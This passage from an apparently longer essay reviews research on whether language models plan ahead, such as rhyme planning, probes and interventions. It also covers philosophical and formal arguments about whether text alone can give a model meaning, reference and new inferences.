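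I(state; next token | text so far) = 0

Once you know the text, the model's state gives you no more information about which token will come next. Jahrens and Martinetz conclude that the next token is chosen only when software samples it.

They seem to be right about the game, because a chatbot that claims to have picked scissors without writing it down usually hasn't picked anything. But their definition of a thought is much too narrow for the question of originality, because it rules out every process that is completely determined by its starting point. A program that searches for proofs by fixed rules is such a process, and it can still find a proof that nobody knew. Turing made a similar point when he denied that learning a fact means seeing all its consequences at once.

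To test whether a model plans, researchers can change something it computes early on and check whether this affects what it writes later.

### A rabbit at the end of the line

Rhyme is a convenient test of planning because the second line of a couplet has to end with a word that rhymes with the first. A model could write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only when it gets to the end, or it could pick the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it.

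Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning by two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes it to write that word, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause the model to write a context that suits the word, which they call backward planning. A model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may meet only the first condition. It may represent Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas", and this may be why it later writes "Austin", but it would have written "is" without that representation.

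When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They examined the model using a second network that approximates parts of it with 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or rhyme. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although the researchers had expected it to improvise.

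Because the second network is only an approximation, the researchers checked the result by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit". The earlier word "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal, also disappeared, because the "rabbit" features had been promoting it. The researchers could also make the model end the line on "green", which doesn't rhyme, by adding a "green" feature from another poem. Doing the same at other positions in the prompt had no effect.

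They then added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. After a line about the gentle light of a silver moon, for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the lines the researchers list among their successes, though, ends in "a timid hare", so the "rabbit" feature may have as much to do with the animal as with the word.

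These interventions are good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans, in both of Hanna and Ameisen's senses. It is less clear how often it does so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may have improvised the rest, or their tools may have missed the plan. They also chose their examples from cases where the method worked, and say it gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

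### Information that anyone can read, and information that the model uses

Finding information in a model about what it will write later is much easier than showing that the model uses that information. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded the internal states of eight open models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, at the end of a prompt, before the models had written anything. They then trained small networks, called probes, to predict features of the whole answer from these states, including its length, the number of steps in a mathematical solution, and which animal would appear in a story. In another task, the model explained its reasoning before answering a multiple-choice question, and the probe had to predict the answer before the model had written the explanation.

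The probes did better than chance on all six tasks, and most of what they had learned carried over to prompts from other datasets. They also predicted the length of an answer better than the models themselves, which estimated it poorly. Dong and colleagues concluded that the models plan at least part of an answer as soon as they have read the prompt.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Anyone who reads "Write a detailed history of Portugal" can predict a long answer, and a probe might do the same from the model's representation of the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far ahead, even though the program has no plan. *Before the Choice* (2026) distinguishes three reasons why a state might reveal later options: the state may represent facts about the situation from which the options follow,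 the model may have already computed the consequences, or the probe may have learned to compute them. All three can be true together. The paper also cites Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, who found information in models about correct continuations that the models didn't go on to write.

Ma and Rui ruled out one trivial explanation, that probes can find this kind of information in any text. Probes they trained on ordinary text predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than a guess based on how common each token is. Similar probes did far better on couplets, where the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average. So the information is there because of the rhyme.

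But even this doesn't show that the model uses the information about the rhyme. If a head at the line break draws on the last word of the first line, the state there will contain that information whether or not anything later uses it. To find out, Ma and Rui replaced that state. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear". They ran the "fear" version, copied the model's state at one position, and put it into the "fright" version at the same position. If the second line now rhymed with "fear", the model must have been using something in the copied state.

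In Gemma-3-27B, copying the state at the line break redirected the rhyme in 63% of samples at the best-performing layer. It almost never did so in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B or in Llama-3.1-70B, although probes could read the rhyme at the line break in all three models. The next table shows what happened when Ma and Rui replaced the state in every layer at once.

| Model | Lines redirected by replacing the state at the rhyme word | Lines redirected by replacing the state at the line break |
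|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

When producing a rhyme, Qwen and Llama seem to use the word "fright" itself rather than the copy of the same information at the line break. Gemma-3-27B moves the information to the line break about halfway through its layers and uses it from there. Ma and Rui traced this to five attention heads, which account for about 90% of the effect. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts with twenty samples each, so the 63% is rough (the 95% confidence interval is 48% to 78%), but this uncertainty is far too small to explain the difference between the models.

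### Why the studies seem to contradict each other

In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights and concluded that planning is universal. Hanna and Ameisen tested models of up to 14 billion weights from one of the same families, Qwen-3, and found that even the largest rarely planned several words ahead. Much of this disagreement stems from differences in which position the researchers changed and what they counted as a plan.

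Maar and colleagues averaged a model's states over 85 lines that ended in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and used the difference to push the model from the first rhyme to the second. Pushing at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but pushing at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The Gemma3 27B result fits the findings of Ma and Rui, who didn't test Gemma2.

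Changing the model's state at the last word of the first line is weaker evidence of planning than it seems. The second line has to rhyme with that word, so changing the state there is a bit like changing the word itself. A model that improvised the second line, and looked back for a rhyme only at the end of it, would also produce the new rhyme. Changing the state at the line break is a better test because the first line is over and the second hasn't begun.

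Maar and colleagues also looked at the words leading up to the rhyme. Gemma2 9B had written the line "Soaring above where true joy will sing", and when they pushed it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then removed the first line and the last word, and asked the model to complete what was left. It produced a word with the right rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words in the line had been leading towards that rhyme.

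Hanna and Ameisen set a harder test. They used 985 opening lines on 43 topics, written by another model so that the couplets wouldn't be famous. Qwen-3 14B completed about 60% of them with a rhyme. When the researchers replaced the features for the original rhyme with features for a new one, the model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so it was planning forward. The words leading up to the rhyme changed too, but they made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the old words did, so there was little sign of backward planning.

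The internal workings of Qwen-3 14B are consistent with this. The model begins the second line of a couplet with little regard to the rhyme. Features that detect the approaching end of the line then become active, and the model attends back to the end of the first line and retrieves its sound. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", becomes active a little earlier and leads the model to write a whole phrase, such as "in the night".

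These short phrases may explain much of what Maar and colleagues found. "Light" is the obvious next word after "bathed in a golden", so a model that sets up only the last three or four words would do well when they asked it to fill in the final one. In Gemma2 9B, the model whose heads they examined most closely, the important heads also had most of their effect towards the end of the line. That would be planning, but on a smaller scale than in the starving rabbit example.

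The results also depend on the tools used to study the model. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to repeat the rabbit experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. The strength of the effects varied by a factor of more than a million, depending mainly on which set of features Jacopin used to represent the model's activity. With one set, injecting a different feature raised the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline, but even then the model gave the target word a probability of less than 1%. A study that reports a single feature in a single model could easily find evidence of planning or fail to find it.

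Jacopin found no plan at the line break. Injecting a word there changed how the next line began, but not its rhyme. In one model, the injected word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, and the line then continued to its usual rhyme, as in "Around the beach he soon found out." To check that badly chosen features weren't to blame, Jacopin also replaced the whole state at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, much as Ma and Rui did with larger models. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without any intervention, a difference small enough to be chance. Jacopin treats the result as a limit on where the original finding applies, not a refutation of it.

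A model that doesn't plan a rhyme may still plan in other tasks. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to a version of Gemma 2 2B trained to follow instructions. It improvised the line "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." But the same model planned in some programming tasks, such as computing the nth tetrahedral number, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. A feature for the "2" in the last bracket was already active when the model read the instruction to find the number. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model dropped the formula and wrote a different program, which failed its tests.

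Hanna and Ameisen's simplest task tests planning over an even shorter distance. To complete a sentence saying that someone who handles financial records is an accountant, a model has to write "an" before it writes "accountant". Qwen-3 14B usually got this right, while the smallest models always wrote "a". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made the larger models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying the features by five made models that had failed much better at it. On a similar task involving subtraction, models that could do the arithmetic still wrote "there are 1 dog" because they hadn't used the answer in time to choose the verb.

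### From small open models to the strongest ones

Outside researchers can't examine a model's internal state unless its developer releases the weights, and they need a lot of computing power to study a big one. So most of the evidence comes from models much weaker than the best ones. Planning tends to increase with model size. Dong and colleagues' probes did better on larger models within a family, and Maar and colleagues' measures also rose with size. Of the Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen examined internally, only the largest could reliably choose "an".

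Extending any of these trends very far would be risky. In Ma and Rui's table, the effect at the line break jumps from 0% in Gemma-3-12B to 67% in Gemma-3-27B. Anyone who had tested only the smaller Gemma models would have predicted no effect in the larger one. But Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as big as Gemma-3-27B and doesn't show the effect, so size alone doesn't produce it. Nobody has yet explained what makes Gemma different.

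The training method may matter more than the model's size. In pre-training, the text supplies "an" even when the model has failed to predict it, so the model never has to finish a sentence it has started badly. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this puts more pressure on it to plan. Their experiments didn't test this idea, but if it is right, there is reason to expect more planning in the leading models of 2026, which have had a great deal of reinforcement learning.

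Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed a way to turn a model's internal state into a description in ordinary English, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, a larger and much stronger model than Claude 3.5 Haiku, completed a couplet, these descriptions indicated that it was planning to end on "rabbit". But a description, like a probe, is evidence about what someone can read in a state, and showing that the model uses that information requires an intervention.

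*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* goes further with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated which changes to the model's state would, on average over a thousand texts, make the model more likely to write that word now or later. This let them list the words that the model was in some sense ready to write at any moment. While the model followed an instruction to count to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the instruction nor the answer. When the researchers suppressed this part of the state, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with more complex internal reasoning, so at least some of these unwritten words contribute to its reasoning. They aren't all plans, though. "Halfway" tracks progress, which helps in carrying out a plan but could also happen without one.

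All these studies look for plans that the model hasn't written down. Leading models can also propose an approach, try it and give it up in the steps they write out before they answer. A model that improvises every rhyme could still follow a plan it wrote three pages earlier. The experiments on small models therefore give very little evidence about whether a leading model can organise a long proof.

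### Does a learned habit of planning count against "only recombines"?

A critic might reply that a model plans rhymes because its training text contains many of them. This is probably true, and pairing a rabbit with a carrot isn't original. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) attributes the rhyme features in small models to the large amount of web poetry and nursery rhymes in their training text. It reports that putting the rhyming words inside the code that web pages use for bold type raised a model's rate of rhyming from 78% to 81%. A rise of three percentage points is weak evidence, but the explanation is still plausible. Hanna and Ameisen also found that "an accountant" and couplets depend on different mechanisms, so these models seem to have learned several separate ways of planning rather than a general ability to plan.

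This reply would apply to people too. Poets learn to plan rhymes by reading and hearing poems, and nobody thinks this makes all their lines unoriginal. How someone acquired a method doesn't settle whether it leads to anything new. But planning doesn't prove originality either. A poet who always decides to rhyme "June" with "moon" before writing the line is planning, even though the rhyme is a cliché. Similarly, the formula the model planned in the tetrahedral example came from a textbook.

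Planning does change the kind of recombination a model can do. If it chose each word only for how well it followed the last few, it could satisfy a distant requirement only by luck. A model that represents the end of the line in advance can look for words that fit both the beginning and the end. The experiments with "green" are better evidence of this than the original "rabbit" example, because the researchers imposed an ending that the poem gave no reason to expect, and the model got from moonlight to "green" by way of a meadow. "Verdant green" isn't good poetry, but it links two things intelligibly, which is what Boden requires of combinational creativity. None of the planning experiments comes close to what she calls transformational creativity, in which the rules themselves change.

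So planning is a good answer to critics who think that a model only looks one word ahead. It's a much weaker answer to the essayist, who had already conceded it and complained that the model's structures aren't "coupled to a world". Researchers call a feature "rabbit" because it is active in texts about rabbits and changing it changes whether the model writes the word. A critic can accept all of that and still doubt that anything in the model is about rabbits.

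## The reply that text alone can carry meaning

A critic can argue that if nothing in a model is about rabbits, the model can't have ideas about them, new or old. Specialists disagree about whether training on text alone leaves a model in that position. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

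### The octopus test

The best-known version of the objection is in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by Bender and Koller (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer whatever A writes. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

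Small talk goes well, because an answer only has to fit the conversation. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!" The octopus sends the same reply, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus can't give a useful answer. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar question.

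The story depends on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a relation between forms and communicative intents. Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. An intent is what a speaker is trying to get across, and it concerns something outside language, even if only an imaginary world. We can picture the relation as a list of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that someone can use it to convey. To understand e is to work out i. The octopus has seen many expressions but no intents, so more eavesdropping won't help it pair them up. If its answer about the catapult made sense, that was because A supplied the meaning.

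Bender and Koller apply the same reasoning to computer code. They imagine a model that is trained on all the Java programs on GitHub and then asked to run one. The programs don't include their outputs, so the model has had no chance to learn what running them does. Bender and Koller concede that a lot of code comes with unit tests, which state what a piece of code should produce. They count these as partial grounding, but say that a developer would have to equip the model to recognise and interpret them. This requirement looks too strong. A model that has to predict the expected result in a test will do better if it works out what the code does, so ordinary training already pushes it in that direction.

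The octopus story both predicts what a learner will fail to do and defines what it lacks. Any leading chatbot can now give sensible advice about bears and sticks, which counts against the prediction but doesn't cleanly refute it, because those models have learned from more than form, and Bender and Koller explicitly exempt systems that do. The octopus also had only two people's conversation to learn from, while a model's training text includes camping manuals.

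The definition is harder to test. Researchers had already built translation systems from models trained on separate texts in two languages, with no examples of translation. Bender and Koller admit that their conclusion would seem to be wrong if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, but they suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. This position is consistent, but it means a learner could lack meaning in their sense and still do almost anything with words, perhaps including producing a new idea.

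### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the definition. They think Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that words get their meaning from reference, the connection between a word and the thing it stands for. Many words, such as "justice", have no obvious referent. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although there probably isn't one, and "perpetual motion machine" although there can't be. They can also reason about a king of San Francisco, and conclude that he would live in the Presidio, a park there that used to be a military base.

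Ordinary objects raise a similar problem. Most people picture a postage stamp as a small piece of printed paper, but they would still recognise stamps made of clear glass or sold as codes that exist only online. Nobody learned the word by considering all these cases. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that something is a stamp, roughly, if you pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. The meaning of "stamp" therefore depends on "payment", "letter" and "delivery", so when credit cards became a way to pay, people immediately knew they could buy stamps with them.

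Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory. It holds that a concept's meaning lies largely in how it relates to other concepts. In physics, for example, f = ma (force equals mass times acceleration) relates three concepts without exactly defining any of them, and people who couldn't say what mass ultimately is can still use the equation to solve problems.

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" refers to or what coconuts look like. But people used the word "water" meaningfully long before chemists discovered that water is H₂O.

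Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can teach conceptual roles because those roles helped to produce it, just as astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. They also mention a result that bears directly on the serialisation argument. In 1980, Norman Packard and colleagues showed that you can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system that varies in several dimensions from a record of just one of them over time. Language isn't a physical system of that kind, so the result proves nothing about thoughts, but it is another case in which a one-dimensional record holds more than it seems to.

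Another of their examples is AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Some proteins fold around a zinc ion. AlphaFold was trained without data on these ions, yet it often arranged the surrounding parts of the protein correctly, with a space for the ion in the middle. The zinc had affected the protein shapes in the training data, and the network had learned that effect from them.

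The obvious difficulty for conceptual role theory is that the same pattern of relations can fit different things. If someone swapped every colour for its opposite on the colour wheel, neighbouring colours would still be neighbours. A learner that knew only these relations might know that orange lies between red and yellow, but not which colour in front of it was orange.

### Colour without sight

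Colour is therefore a good test of how much a learner can get from relations alone. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, who found that the relations between a text-only model's internal representations of colour words resembled the relations between the colours themselves. They also cite Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who found that a few examples connecting words to the world were enough for models to line up the rest of their structure with it. This suggests that a text-only model may lack only a few examples showing how the structure it has already learned corresponds to the world.

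People blind from birth learn about colour in a similar way, by relying on what others tell them. In 1978 Gloria Marmor asked blind students to judge how similar various colours were, and their judgements roughly matched the colour wheel. In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared what blind and sighted adults knew about the colours of objects. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups thought two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to be the same colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. They also made similar inferences about objects the researchers had invented.

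The blind participants had learned from language why things have the colours they do better than they had learned isolated facts such as which things are yellow, the reverse of what one might expect. If this holds more widely, it matters for originality, because people use explanations to deal with cases nobody has told them about. The participants also had bodies, other senses and a lifetime of conversation, so their success doesn't prove that text would have been enough. The colour results from text-only models help to fill that gap, although they concern the similarity of colours and not the reasons why objects have them.

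### Making sense of nonsense

In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026), Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas took passages of English and replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words with random, pronounceable nonsense. They replaced a repeated word with the same nonsense each time. They kept the word order, endings such as "-ed" and "-ing", small words such as "the" and "if", and the numbers. Then they asked a model to translate the result into normal English, so the model had to work without knowing the replaced words.

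One passage, from an unpublished text, included the sentence "He dwushed a ghanc zawk." On its own, the sentence could mean that he ate a toasted bagel or bought a used book. But a few lines earlier a woman had "ghunged up a staught zawk, and thwuiffed down", and the passage contained other clues. A model translated the sentence as "He dragged a spare chair", and in the original he dragged a second chair.

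To rule out memorization of the originals, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also used material too recent to be in the training data, including a sports report published the day they tested it and a Reddit post only a few days old. The translations kept the general situation but got many details wrong.

| Original passage | What the model recovered | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law overrides state law, with an example about hearing aid labels | The legal principle and how the example illustrates it | Hearing aids became cigarettes |
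| An American football player's new contract after an unusually good season | The sport, the player's statistics and a one-year deal for $12 million | The teams, and "relative mediocrity" became "steady growth" |
| A shopper asks whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw | A shopper tries a food, worries about the label and finds conflicting advice | The bacon became MSG from a Chinese grocery |

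When the researchers put the word "Netherlands" back into the last passage, the model changed its answer to smoked beef from a Dutch supermarket, which is very close to the right answer. That one real word let it use what it had learned about Dutch food. Even the numbers in the sports report helped, because 88 of something for 884 of something else looks like catches and yards to anyone who has read a lot about football.

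These examples are mostly hand-picked. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also scored the translations of 150 passages, each 250 words long, by how similar they were to the originals, but they say their full results are still to come. The examples do show that a model can do this at least sometimes. They are also hard to reconcile with the idea that a model only looks up stored phrases, since nobody had ever written "dwushed" next to "zawk".

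Where the model made mistakes, it had filled the gaps with something typical, so a writer who thought a player had been mediocre for seven years became one who admired his steady growth. The Anvilwright essayist predicted this kind of error, a plausible structure that isn't the writer's own. Pattern matching works best on the parts of a passage that resemble other passages, and the new idea in a text is usually the part that least resembles others.

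Tasks where the typical answer is wrong are a better test of whether models can go beyond what is typical. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) set such tasks in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. (Bender and others introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for a program that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning.) Zimmerman and colleagues described invented languages with rules that are rare or unknown in real ones, and gave the models no example sentences. They ran each of five model set-ups 50 times on each rule. Some tasks required translating into the new language, and familiar word patterns often led away from the right answer.

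For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules most of the models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. The models still had a strong tendency to follow familiar patterns, and the one base model shifted less in the right direction than the others. Zimmerman and colleagues present this as evidence that models can form some abstractions from meaning, but don't claim that models understand as people do. The models didn't invent the rules, but they worked out what would follow from rules they hadn't practiced using in their training text.

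### What unlimited text can't settle

None of these experiments shows how far learning from text could go in principle. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) made the argument about unit tests precise enough to prove something. They imagined a learner that can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context and always gets a true answer. It can ask any finite number of questions. It has to represent each expression in a way that shows, in every context, which other expressions have the same value. This learner is better off than any reader, because a reader sees only the comparisons that people happened to write down.

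Whether it can succeed depends on a property that Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. A language is strongly transparent if an expression has the same value wherever it can validly appear. Simple arithmetic is an example, since 2 + 6 is 8 in any sum. For these languages the learner can use a mechanical method:

1. List all possible strings of symbols in a fixed order.
2. Compare the expression with each string in turn until one has the same value.
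3. Use that string's position in the list as the representation.

The search always ends because every expression matches itself. "2 + 6" and "8" get the same position because the first string that matches one also matches the other.

Most languages aren't like this. In a program, x can be 2 in one place and 7 in another, and in English "she" can refer to different people. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of small programming languages for which the task is impossible. Each language has a fixed value M, which may be any whole number or infinity, and a function that returns whether a number n is less than M. Suppose the learner tries every n up to a million and the function returns true each time. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,000,001. However many numbers the learner tries, some larger finite M would produce the same results as an infinite one, so the learner can't work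 out how the function behaves for every n from any finite set of tests.

More text wouldn't remove this limit, but it applies to guaranteed, exact success on every language in a family designed to be difficult. A learner who never found out whether M was infinite could still answer correctly for every number it had tried. A human given the same answers couldn't find out either, although a human with access to the computer might be able to look up M, which is the advantage of grounding. Merrill and colleagues don't make strong claims about English, though they expect it to be harder than code. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) derives a different limit, on how well anyone can recover a speaker's intended meaning from an utterance without its context.

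Experiments with small networks fit the theory. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) trained models only on expressions from a strongly transparent logical language, and the models learned to evaluate and compare those expressions consistently. They had difficulty when the language was no longer transparent but otherwise the same.

Other work by some of the same people is more hopeful. One sentence entails another when the second is true in every situation where the first is. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved that if speakers behave in certain ways, the probabilities of texts can be used to determine which sentences entail which.

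In the simplest version, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe to be true. Suppose that John is equally likely to have no cats, one cat or two, that speakers know how many he has, and that they can say only three things: x, "John has at least two cats"; y, "John has at least one cat"; and z, "John has no cats". If he has two cats, x and y are both true, and a speaker picks each half the time. If he has one, the speaker can only say y. The probabilities of some two-sentence texts are then:

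| Text | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| x, then x | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 | 1/12 |
| x, then y | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 | 1/12 |
| y, then y | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 × 1 | 5/12 |
| y, then x | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 | 1/12 |

After x, a speaker is as likely to say y as to repeat x, and this happens exactly when x entails y. After y, a speaker is five times as likely to repeat y as to say x, so y doesn't entail x. Someone who knew these probabilities could work out both facts without knowing what a cat is.

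Real people don't choose true sentences at random, and they rarely repeat themselves. Merrill and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem about speakers who try to be informative and brief. For them, x entails y exactly when

p(x, then y) / p(x, then stop) = p(y, then y) / p(y, then stop)

The right-hand side measures how often speakers repeat y when they could have stopped. If x already tells the listener everything in y, adding y after x is as pointless as saying y twice, so the two sides are equal.

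Applying the test by counting sentences would take a lot of data. Entailments between four-word sentences would need about 10^10 sentences, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and entailments between ten-word sentences would need about 10^17. A language model might avoid the need for so much data because it can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, but Merrill and colleagues doubted that the models of 2022 did so accurately enough. The theorem also assumes an ideal model and idealised speakers. Still, it disproves the claim that text contains only form, because people say things for reasons, and their reasons affect which sentences follow which.

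### Do a model's words refer?

Entailment relates sentences to each other, so a critic can accept all this and still ask what connects any of those sentences to cats. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) reply that the connection may not require the model to have experienced cats itself.

Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Luke, who had never heard of Peano until he read in a short article that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. The claim is false, because the proof was Gödel's, but it is a false claim about Peano. Luke's word "Peano" must therefore refer to Peano, even though Luke has never met him and the only thing of substance he believes about him is true of someone else. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they wouldn't have said anything about anybody. The difference, according to Mandelkern and Linzen,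 is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

Philosophers call this view externalism because it holds that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam defended it with the example of someone who can't tell an elm from a beech. If this person points at an elm and says "That's a beech", the statement is false, so their word "beech" still refers to beeches. They rely on other people to know the difference.

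The text in a model's training data has a history too. People wrote "Peano" because other people had, in a chain that leads back to the man. So Mandelkern and Linzen think the question is whether a model belongs to the community that uses the name. They say they have no decisive argument that it does. Belonging may require at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does, and they leave open whether models can have one. But they warn against asking more of a model than of a small child, who refers to things without any theory of reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, deny that models have the necessary intentions, and argue that neither deferring to a community nor having conceptual roles can make up for the lack.

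In their rejoinder *On the referential capacity of language models* (first released in 2024 and published in a journal in June 2026), Baggio and Murphy object that externalism works only for a narrow class of words. Names and words such as "water" may trace back to something in the world, but it's unclear what "democracy" would trace back to. "Here" and "now" depend on where and when someone is speaking, and a model isn't anywhere in the relevant sense. More fundamentally, they hold that it is people who refer, not words. People do this by using words with intentions and with minds that connect language to a view of the world, and Baggio and Murphy argue that models lack the mental structures for this.

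The point about "here" is a good one, and Mandelkern and Linzen's examples don't answer it. Another of Baggio and Murphy's objections is weaker. They ask whether a model trained only on accidental ant trails would have any philosophical significance, even if it wrote as fluently and accurately as one trained on Wikipedia, and they think it obviously wouldn't. Externalists can agree, because on their theory the model's words wouldn't refer if the ants' marks had no history of use.

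Suppose the ants in the ant-trail example had happened to trace the whole of Wikipedia, and a model trained on the trails had exactly the same weights as a model trained on Wikipedia itself. An externalist would say that the word "Peano" refers to the mathematician when the Wikipedia model writes it, but refers to no one when the ant-trail model does. Yet both models would write the same sentences with the same probabilities, and if one produced a new proof, so could the other. This kind of reference therefore makes no difference to what a model can come up with.

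Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that reference depends on whether training has selected a model's internal states for carrying information that guides successful behaviour. On their account, learning to predict text can sometimes achieve this, and adding a camera or a robot body doesn't guarantee it. This would tie reference more closely to ability than an account based on history alone, but it would also mean that a text-only model might have both reference and ability.

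Baggio and Murphy themselves don't want to treat a model's output as empty. If "Peano taught in Bologna" weren't about anyone, nobody could call it false. They suggest that a model's summary of papers on electrons can be about electrons even if the model can't refer to them, and that people can then check the summary against the facts. In saying so, they concede most of what originality requires, because a new, correct idea about electrons is worth having whether or not its source could refer to an electron.

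### New inferences from old relations

If a model has learned how concepts relate, it may be able to draw a conclusion that no text states. Mathematics is the clearest case, because a proof in geometry depends only on the axioms that relate "point" and "line", not on what those words refer to. Lobachevsky's geometry began as a set of consequences of axioms that didn't match anyone's picture of space. Working out where a king of San Francisco would live is a simpler example, since it requires combining some knowledge of kings with some knowledge of San Francisco.

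Rothschild gives a reason to think text is an unusually good medium for this. *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, not much more than 30 seconds of very low-quality video. The novel leaves out almost everything a camera would record and keeps what people care about. Rothschild argues that this compression makes it feasible to draw inferences across many subjects at once, and notes that only AI systems trained extensively on language had become good at general reasoning. So the compression that the essayist says destroys thought may be part of what makes it possible to learn to reason from text.

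Outside mathematics, a model can't confirm an idea from the relations among concepts alone. A chemist who has read everything about two compounds might infer that they will react, but has to mix them to find out. A model trained on text is in the same position, except that it needs a person, a robot or a laboratory's software to do the mixing. The essayist's demand for something "coupled to a world" is therefore reasonable for testing an idea, but it's much less clear that having the idea requires such a coupling.

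## Can many texts together reveal what one sentence hides?

*a compression of a compression* compares a sentence to a shadow cast by a thought, from which nobody can recover the thought. Cheng and Cotterell have proved something close to this for a single utterance, and their theorem is the strongest formal support for the serialisation argument.

### A ceiling on guessing what a speaker meant

In the theorem, M is the meaning a speaker intends, U is the utterance, and C is the context, which covers everything else the speaker and listener share, including the earlier conversation.

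Cheng and Cotterell measure uncertainty by entropy, written H and counted in bits. Four equally likely possibilities amount to two bits. H(M | U) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains, on average, for someone who has only the utterance. It splits into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty about M that remains for a listener who knows both the utterance and the context. I(M; C | U) is the uncertainty about M that the context removes for a listener who knows only the utterance. Since people mostly understand each other, Cheng and Cotterell assume that H(M | U, C) is small.

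Suppose an engineer has four equally likely things to report: the bridge has rusty cables, the bridge carries lorries that are too heavy, the ferry leaks, or the ferry carries too many passengers. The engineer says only "The bridge isn't safe" or "The ferry isn't safe". The sentence removes one of the two bits of uncertainty about what the engineer means, so H(M | U) is 1 bit. A colleague who can also see what the engineer is pointing at has no uncertainty left, so H(M | U, C) is 0 and I(M; C | U) is 1 bit. Someone who has only the sentence has to choose between two equally likely meanings, and will be right half the time at best.

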